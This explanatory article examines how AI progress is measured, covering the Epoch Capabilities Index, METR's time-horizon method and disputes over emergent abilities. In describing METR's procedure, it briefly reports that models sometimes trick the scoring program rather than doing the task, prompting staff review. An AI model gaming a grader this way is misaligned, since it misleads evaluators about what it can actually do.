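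The index has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI could add 100 to every capability and difficulty without changing the predicted scores, because the differences between capabilities and difficulties would stay the same. It could also double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope, and the predicted scores would still not change. The 2025 paper set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.7. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ratios between scores depend on these conventions. GPT-5's score was about 1.5 times that of the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 2025 scale, but is only 1.15 times as high on the current one.

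Changing the units of the scores doesn't affect how the gaps between models compare. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4 scored 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini was about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It would still be about halfway if Epoch AI multiplied every score by 20 and added 100. The paper suggests using familiar jumps like these to interpret the scores, but acknowledges that people's impressions of how much better one model is than another are vague and may also reflect speed and price.

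### Does the index have equal units?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a 10-point jump should in theory be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. If that is right, the index is an interval scale, and a steeper line on an ECI chart means faster progress.

The spacing comes from the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose. By that curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes about as much capability as going from 88% to 95%. This has to be true of every benchmark in the index, but no experiment has established it. A different curve would give different spacing, as the three Tier 4 scores from earlier illustrate.

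| Assumed curve | From 83.0% to 90.2% | From 90.2% to 97.6% | Second step compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 7.2 | 7.4 | about the same |
| Normal (bell-curve) distribution | 0.34 | 0.68 | 2.0 times |
| Logistic | 0.63 | 1.49 | 2.3 times |

With only three problems in each step, these figures are no guide to how much the models improved. But they show how much the choice of curve matters near a ceiling. The two steps are equal on the straight line, but on the logistic curve the second is more than twice as large as the first.

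Swapping one S-curve for another would matter less for the index as a whole, since most models have some scores in the middle range, where such curves are similar. ECI scores also have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of ECI. That is reassuring about the general picture but not about the pace of progress. Ranks are a very poor measure of pace, because a company could release ten small upgrades instead of one large one and raise the top rank by ten places.

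A good fit to the data can't settle the matter either. Define a new quantity, S = e^C, and do the same for difficulty, T = e^D. The ECI formula then becomes

score = S^α / (S^α + T^α)

Rewriting the model in terms of S = e^C leaves its predicted score for every model on every benchmark unchanged. Three models with C values of 1, 2 and 3 have S values of about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so steady progress in C appears as exponential growth in S. Benchmark results can't be used to tell which scale really measures capability, because both fit them equally well. With a slope of 1, S is a Bradley-Terry strength, with benchmarks as the opponents.

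Psychologists have disputed for decades whether human tests measure ability in equal units. An IQ score is based on a person's rank, converted to a bell curve by convention, so nobody can say whether the step from 85 to 100 represents the same difference in intelligence as the step from 130 to 145. Joel Michell has long argued that psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, assumes that abilities are quantities with equal units without testing this.

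Unlike most human tests, the ECI is also based on little data and on benchmarks that keep changing in response to the models. A good exam bank may contain hundreds of questions, each tried out on thousands of people, while the ECI has a few dozen benchmarks and about 200 models. If AI progress slowed just as designers began to write benchmarks that separated models more sharply, scores on the new benchmarks would still climb quickly. The index can correct for this by giving those benchmarks steeper slopes, but only if the logistic curve is the right shape for old and new benchmarks alike. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is especially hard to estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its method probably overestimates it, because most models' scores on them are still close to the floor.

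Epoch AI still has a good practical case for the index. Its scores follow a roughly straight line over time, even though the method uses no information about release dates or computing power, and its ranking of models matches what people find when they use them. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope together explained about 81% of the variation in scores. The index therefore measures something real about the models, even if nobody can say what one unit of it means.

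Epoch AI claims only that a change in the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows progress getting faster or slower, which is less than some readers of its charts assume. It calls absolute ECI values meaningless by themselves and warns that other things people care about may not rise in a straight line with the index.

The 2025 paper tested how well the method could detect such a change, using simulated data in which capability suddenly began to grow twice as fast. Under realistic conditions, the method detected the change within two or three months. But when the simulated data contained no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so the paper recommends using it only as a prompt for further investigation. The simulation also treated capability as a quantity with equal units, so the results can't show whether real capability is such a quantity.

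The index is reliable for ranking models that were tested on different benchmarks, and for roughly predicting a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on. A claim that progress doubled in speed is much less well supported, because it depends on the logistic curve being right. The general direction of the line doesn't depend on that assumption, because the line will rise under any curve that keeps the models in the same order.

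### What a single number leaves out

The ECI also assumes that models differ along one dimension, but Epoch AI's own results show that a model's relative strength can vary by subject. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, meaning it did as well on them as a model with an overall ECI of 170 would be expected to do. This was higher than its overall and software engineering scores. Anthropic's Claude models have usually done better in software engineering, and worse in mathematics, than their overall scores would predict.

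The overall score therefore depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. If it added several hard programming benchmarks, models that are good at programming would move up without having changed. The score also depends on arbitrary choices about how to divide benchmarks. In the 2025 version, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would have roughly doubled its influence, because the method used each benchmark's average score rather than answers to individual questions.

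Epoch AI tries to limit such problems by choosing varied benchmarks and running many tests itself, so that companies can't supply only their best results. It can't remove them entirely, because developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index would make open models look closer to the best closed ones than they are.

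### Attempts at better scales

One way to get firmer units is to use only questions with the same slope. An extra unit of ability then adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer on every question, however hard it is. Psychometricians call this the Rasch model, and its scale has the same kind of equal intervals as Elo ratings. Finding enough AI benchmarks that meet this condition would be difficult. Even then, the units would measure the odds of answering test questions correctly, and readers would still have to work out how those odds relate to real mathematical or programming work. Researchers can instead drop the assumption about the curve's shape and settle for a scale that gives only a ranking.

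*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores models on four axes instead of one. It scores each setting for how long a model thinks separately, whereas the ECI uses a model's best score on each benchmark. It also adds human results, so that a chart can show models against several levels of human performance, which are easier to picture than an abstract score of 150. But the article calls it "arguably quite objectionable" to put people and AI on one axis, since they tend to find different things hard. It leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy, and such choices can move the human levels up or down relative to the models.

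*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) makes a more thorough attempt. Its General Scales framework rates questions by what they demand instead of by how many models get them right. The researchers wrote 18 scoring guides for demands such as reasoning, specialist knowledge and awareness of one's own uncertainty. Each guide describes what a question requires at each level, starting from level 0 for no demand. A language model then used the guides to rate thousands of questions from 63 tasks.

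Next, the researchers measured how often each of 15 language models succeeded on questions at each level. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. This gives each model a profile of 18 abilities instead of one score. A model's place on these scales doesn't depend on which other models took the test, as it does with Elo or the ECI. The scales also have no built-in ceiling, because researchers can add harder questions and higher levels without moving the old ones.

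The ratings also showed what some benchmarks were measuring. One based on civil service exams was meant to test logical reasoning but also required specialist knowledge. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, had only medium-difficulty questions, so it couldn't distinguish among weak models or among strong ones.

The strongest evidence for the framework is that it predicts results on individual questions. Predictions based on the demand ratings were more accurate than those based directly on the questions' text, especially on benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen. Predicting new results is a harder test than explaining scores already in the data, and it is useful to anyone who wants to know whether a model will cope with a new task.

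The framework does less to solve the problem of equal units. Whether the step from level 2 to level 3 in reasoning is as large as the one from level 3 to level 4 depends on how the researchers worded the levels. But readers can at least look up what each level requires, while they can't look up what separates a score of 162 from a score of 166 on the ECI.

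## What does the length of task an AI can complete tell us?

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. This makes it easier to picture than four points on the ECI, because most people can imagine a job that would take a skilled programmer an afternoon. Each model gets a number of minutes or hours, on a scale with a true zero and no maximum. METR's plot of these numbers since 2019 has become one of the best-known charts of AI progress.

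Task length always refers to the time a human needs, not the time a model spends working. METR explains that AI agents are faster than humans largely because they take fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no usable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.

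Next, METR gives the tasks to a model, along with software that lets it run programs and use other tools. The model makes six to eight attempts at each task, and a scoring program marks each one as a success or failure. Staff review suspicious attempts, because models sometimes trick the scoring program instead of doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task. Alexander Barry's research note for METR (2026) gives the formula:

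p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, and σ is the same logistic curve as in the ECI. For each model, the fit estimates h and the slope β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate:

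horizon at p = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For example, a hypothetical model might have an h of 4 hours and a β of 2/3. For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, and raising that to the power of 1.5 gives 1/8. Its 80% horizon is therefore an eighth of 4 hours, or 30 minutes. The table shows more of the curve.

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
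| 1 hour | 72% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 39% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

A second model with the same h and a β of 1 would have an 80% horizon of one hour. It would be more reliable than the first on short tasks and less reliable on very long ones, but a chart of 50% horizons would show both at the same height.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

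METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out and finish in an hour. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem.

### From under an hour to 27 hours

METR published its first results in March 2025, in the earliest version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper combined two collections of longer tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, with 66 short new ones. The tasks took humans from one second to 16 hours. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that this may have sped up to every four months in 2024.

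By the end of 2025, the best models could do most of the 170 tasks in METR's set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger set of 228 tasks, released in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed another 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing or their scoring was faulty or easy to trick. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

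METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives four of them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | With 170 tasks | With 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 to 94) | 60 min (32 to 106) |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
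| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |

Estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer models mostly rose, so the trend line became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). This raised the estimated growth from 4.6 to 6.9 times a year, almost entirely because of the choice of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at about 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models.

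The next jump came within weeks, when METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. After the Opus 4.6 estimate, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos.

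In METR's update of 20 November 2026, which uses harder tasks, Kinniment and colleagues report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. They also report that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse if the work called for judgement.

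An increase from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is a doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's figure. It also makes Cotra's January forecast look more accurate than it did in March. But neither comparison is exact, because a horizon on the new tasks may not be equivalent to the same horizon on the old ones.

### Why single horizons are so uncertain

To work out a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws random sets of tasks from its own collection and refits the curve. The intervals are wide because a few tasks can change the estimate. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, writes in a METR note on its limitations that the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Comparisons between models are a little more precise because errors in their horizons tend to go in the same direction, but Kwa still thinks it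 makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

The original collection had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons fell for much of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, which suggests a horizon of more than an hour. Its official figure was lower because it failed all six tasks that take two to four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity puzzles.

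The longest tasks matter even when a model fails all of them, because they show where its ability ends. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an example from a different set of tasks, which the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Most were short, and the first estimate of the time horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten invented groups of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail them all, cut the estimate to about 19 minutes.

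Long tasks are expensive to time. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. In the 228-task version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

Measured times aren't very precise either. Barry compared different people's times on the same task and found that 80% of individual attempts were within about a factor of three of the task's true length. For estimates, the factor was four. A task listed at 16 hours could therefore easily have a true length of five hours or 48. These errors don't simply average out, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose listed lengths are too high.

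Barry tried to correct for this by adding more random error to the task lengths, seeing how the horizons changed, and extending the pattern back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry puts little weight on the exact number and can't rule out a correction of anywhere from nothing to 60%.

METR normally leaves out failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. This is about as large as Barry's correction for Opus 4.6, but in the opposite direction, though there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out exactly.

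### Better results, shorter horizon

The shape of the curve causes a stranger problem. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost always succeed at very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even trivial ones. Because the curve gives these failures such a low probability, each one greatly worsens the fit. The fitting procedure compensates by flattening the curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length.

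Barry tested the size of this effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A model that became more reliable at easy tasks could therefore appear lower on METR's main chart.

METR had also made the curves too flat by mistake, because its software penalized steep slopes until March 2026. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

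Barry also tried about ten other reasonable ways to draw the curve. For Opus 4.6, the highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the 80% horizons varied by a factor of two. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used one slope for all models instead of a separate slope for each.

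### Why the trend is more reliable than the values

If the people METR timed all took twice as long as they should have, every task length and horizon would be twice as long as it should be. On a log axis, doubling every value moves the whole line up without changing its slope. Even a tenfold error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only 3.3 doubling times, which is almost two years at the original doubling time of seven months and about one year at the current 3.6 months.

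METR treats each task length as exactly known, even when it rests on a single attempt or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data carried the uncertainty about how long people take through to the models' time horizons and the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%. If all the human times were off in the same direction by the usual difference between two people, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

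These variations changed the human times but kept METR's tasks the same. Switching from 170 to 228 tasks had a bigger effect, shortening the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, so the result doesn't mean the doubling time is known to within 10%.

ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that no one can test with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, its time estimates for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks. Suppose the people who did the longest tasks worked twice as fast as the rest. A task listed at 8 hours would take the others 16, so the horizon would have doubled once more than the chart shows, and progress would be faster than METR reports.

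Experts may also have overestimated the length of the long tasks that nobody timed, which would be an error in the other direction. Kwa argues that such an error can't change the long-run trend much, because task lengths span a range of about 10,000 to 1, or 13 doublings. An error that grew steadily to a factor of two over that range would change the doubling time by about 8%.

The same error would be serious over shorter periods. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that it could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. In the 228-task results, the horizon rose more than fivefold, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If the estimated lengths of the tasks that determine the upper figure were double the true lengths, the real rise would be less than threefold.

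### Is every tenfold rise the same size?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. If this is true, equal distances on a log chart of time horizons represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at UC Berkeley, started from the version with one slope for all models and replaced its straight line with a flexible curve:

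log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log t)

In this formula, α is the AI's ability and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it be steep in some places and flat in others, as long as difficulty never falls when tasks get longer. All 26 AIs share the same f, so the data from every AI help determine its shape.

They fitted the curve in two ways. The fuller version is an item response theory (IRT) model that estimates a separate difficulty for each task, since two tasks that take people an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. It also allows for similarities between tasks in the same family, and for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

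The fitted curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

As an invented example, suppose difficulty is 5.0 for 3-minute tasks, 5.3 for 30-minute tasks and 8.3 for 5-hour tasks, and β is 1. A model with an ability of 5.0 succeeds on half of the 3-minute tasks and 43% of the 30-minute tasks. It needs only 0.3 more ability to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30. The next tenfold rise, to 5 hours, needs another 3.0, which is ten times as much.

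To test whether the curve was a real improvement, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both versions of the curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. The difference was inconclusive for most individual AIs, and the evidence is strongest when all the results are combined.

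The straight and flexible curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis changes how we interpret progress in 2023 and 2024 more than it changes current horizons. Some of the rise in horizons in those years reflects small gains in ability that carried models across the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and they point out that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons.

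### Two plots for checking the measure

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two diagnostic plots alongside the usual chart to help readers judge *construct validity*, which is how well a measure captures what it is taken to measure.

The plot shows each task as a dot, with human time on the horizontal axis and estimated difficulty for AI on the vertical axis, and the curve f runs through the dots. A steep curve with the dots close to it means human time is a good guide to difficulty. A reference line shows the slope the curve would have if human time accounted for half of the variation in difficulty. Where the curve is flatter than this line, as it is between 2 and 30 minutes, a longer horizon is a poor guide to how much better a model has become.

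The other plot has release dates along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. It has a separate line for each of seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. If the lines are far apart, the time a task takes people separates easy tasks from hard ones. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes run close together, because a model that can do one kind of task can usually do the other. A reader can also see how much better a new model is at hour-long tasks, which a 50% horizon doesn't show directly.

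The plots cover only part of construct validity. Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks are representative of real software work, that a single score is enough to describe each AI's ability, and that the human completion times are reliable. Critics have disputed all three assumptions.

They also plotted the ability score, α, instead of the horizon. Once rescaled to fit METR's chart, the score was almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the improved horizon estimates they had made. METR's chart may therefore work better as a general measure of software ability, labelled in minutes, than as an exact record of the task lengths models can manage.

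This fits with an older criticism that METR's trend can be reproduced fairly well from each model's overall share of tasks solved and the list of task lengths, without knowing which tasks the model solved. Other curves also produce the exponential trend, and solving one more task keeps a model on the line only if it happens at the right time, so some critics went too far when they attributed the trend to the choice of a logistic curve. But the horizon does add less information to the share of tasks solved than readers might expect from a measure in units of time.

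### Training for the test

Developers could raise their models' time horizons by training them on tasks similar to METR's. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but a published paper describes what each HCAST task involves, and many are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning jobs. METR had only 14 tasks that were between one and four hours long, so completing one or two more would have been enough to move a model noticeably up the chart in 2025.

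No one has shown that a developer did this deliberately. Developers have good commercial reasons to train models on programming and machine learning, and Kwa notes that any task a computer can mark can also become training material. So even if nobody is trying to cheat, METR's chart is most likely to overstate progress in work that is harder to mark.

Barry's comparison of public and private tasks is the best evidence on this point. Instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public. Leaving out those tasks raised or lowered most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

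Almost all of the difference came from four machine-learning tasks, on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0 and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86 and 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other tasks that involve making a program run better. Barry's explanation, that a few tasks can have a very large effect, seems more likely than cheating.

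### METR's own list of limitations

Kwa also notes that METR's hours are for people new to each task, like a freelancer or a new employee, who need longer than someone who knows the project well. Top engineers at an AI company would also be faster. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise task lengths by about 25%. METR could have defended other choices on all of these, but it mattered most to make the same choice throughout.

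The tasks are tidier than most work because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite measure of success. METR also tends to choose tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, which may favour some kinds of work over others.

Time horizons vary widely between fields. When METR applied the method elsewhere, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models were bad at interpreting what they saw. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for physically making coffee at about two minutes. In some fields, the time a task takes humans hardly predicts whether a model will succeed, so a time horizon has little meaning. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's work on understanding videos as an example.

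A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to when someone can hand work over to a model. If errors are serious and hard to spot, a task may be worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR can't measure horizons at such high rates. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no scoring mistakes. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

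METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't an independent measurement. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten, compared with the factor of two that Barry found by trying different curves.

### Extending the line

METR considers its most important results to be the slope of the long-run trend and the date when the trend line reaches one month of work, or 167 hours. The original trend put that date in 2030. If task length is 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would do so in mid-2028.

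Moss fitted four reasonable trends to the 228-task results and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Some forecasters expect growth faster than exponential, with doublings that keep getting shorter. They argue that an AI able to do everything people can do could complete tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and any trend that reaches that point must eventually become faster than exponential. The argument doesn't establish when this faster growth would begin. Kwa notes that in one forecasting model, changing the assumption about how quickly doublings speed up moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

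Horizons also become harder to interpret as they get longer. People who work on a project for months usually consult colleagues and get feedback from a manager, but none of the tasks in METR's earlier collections involved back-and-forth with a person. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular guidance, or that it can do the whole job alone. Kwa says there is no right answer without tasks that involve such interaction.

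## Why can two measures of the same systems support opposite conclusions?

METR's time horizons grow exponentially, while the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises in nearly a straight line, even though the two charts include many of the same models. Someone who sees only METR's chart may expect explosive growth in ability, while someone who sees only the ECI may expect steady improvement. Both charts can be accurate because they convert performance into numbers differently. The choice of conversion can make steady progress look like a leap, and can even affect whether the gap between two developers seems to close or widen.

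### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A language model's loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, but scores on particular tasks sometimes stay flat over a wide range of compute and then shoot up. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On one arithmetic test, which included adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero over several tenfold increases in training compute, then jumped at about 2×10²² calculations. LaMDA, a family of Google models, made a similar jump at about 10²³. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that researchers had identified 137 such abilities.

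These jumps were hard to foresee. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google then scored above chance with PaLM, a model of broadly the same design, by training it with several times as much compute. Dangerous abilities might appear just as unexpectedly.

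Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates most of the jumps. Suppose an answer takes T steps, such as the digits of a sum, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model scores a point with probability pᵀ. The table shows five invented models, each with a per-step accuracy ten percentage points higher than the last.

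| Chance of getting each step right | Perfect answers, 5 steps | Perfect answers, 20 steps | Average wrong steps out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 7% | 0.003% | 8.2 |
| 69% | 16% | 0.06% | 6.2 |
| 79% | 31% | 0.9% | 4.2 |
| 89% | 56% | 10% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

The last column falls by two from each model to the next, while the column for perfect 20-step answers stays almost flat and then rises from 10% to 82%. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, the first two models would almost certainly score zero and seem to have no ability.

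Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted only perfect answers, the models seemed to improve suddenly on longer answers. When they rescored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. Using extra test questions, they also found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance.

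Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Emergent abilities appeared on only four of its 39 main metrics, and two of those accounted for over 92% of the cases. One of the two gives a point only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model considers the correct option the most likely. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps in performance disappeared. They also created new jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

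Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was improving in small models while scores were still close to chance. But they thought a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jump on tasks where the model only has to choose an option. They also pointed out that the smooth improvement in loss didn't let anyone predict where the jump would come.

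A smooth metric isn't always a better one. If the correct sum is 9,431, the answers 9,432 and 2,431 each have one wrong digit, but the first is off by 1 and the second by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that token edit distance is a poor measure of progress on a word-unscrambling task because it correlates only weakly with exact matches, which are probably what people care about.

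### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Some later experiments found thresholds that a change of metric doesn't remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mix of text and compared their scores with their loss. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which included MMLU and a set of maths word problems, scores stayed at chance until the models' loss fell to about 2.2.

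Du and colleagues still found the threshold on MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark when they measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, which involves no cut-off. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but it can improve without models getting better at identifying the correct option. With four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that assigns 25% to each option has a score of 0.75.

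Once a model's loss fell below the threshold, its scores rose gradually. The study therefore supports the claim that some abilities are hard to predict from weaker models, but not the impression that they appear all at once.

Luck may be part of the explanation, because a model's training starts from random numbers set by a *random seed*. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to do addition and tested them on longer sums than they had practised. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. Most charts show only one model of each size, so the same training method could produce a chart with a sudden jump using one seed and a straight line using another.

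Suppose 30% of training runs produce a model with a certain ability at one model size, and 60% do at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size will see the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed 42% of the time, more often than any other result. A chart of those two models would show the ability appearing suddenly, even though the chance of learning it only doubled.

The two groups were still visible when Zhao and colleagues used loss instead of accuracy, so they weren't the result of a harsh metric. Zhao and colleagues also reset part of a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained it each time on a mix of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies scored close to 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A jump in MMLU score can therefore mean that a model has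 learned the answer format.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the cause of emergent capabilities. They studied ten versions of each size of Pythia, a family of small models with public snapshots from throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied randomly, and some of the smallest never learned it.

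In a typical run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next. By then, the model had learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When Baherwani and colleagues copied those attention patterns into the previous snapshot, that snapshot could do most of the task too. The tasks were very simple, and the largest model had 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so complex skills in large models may not arrive in the same way.

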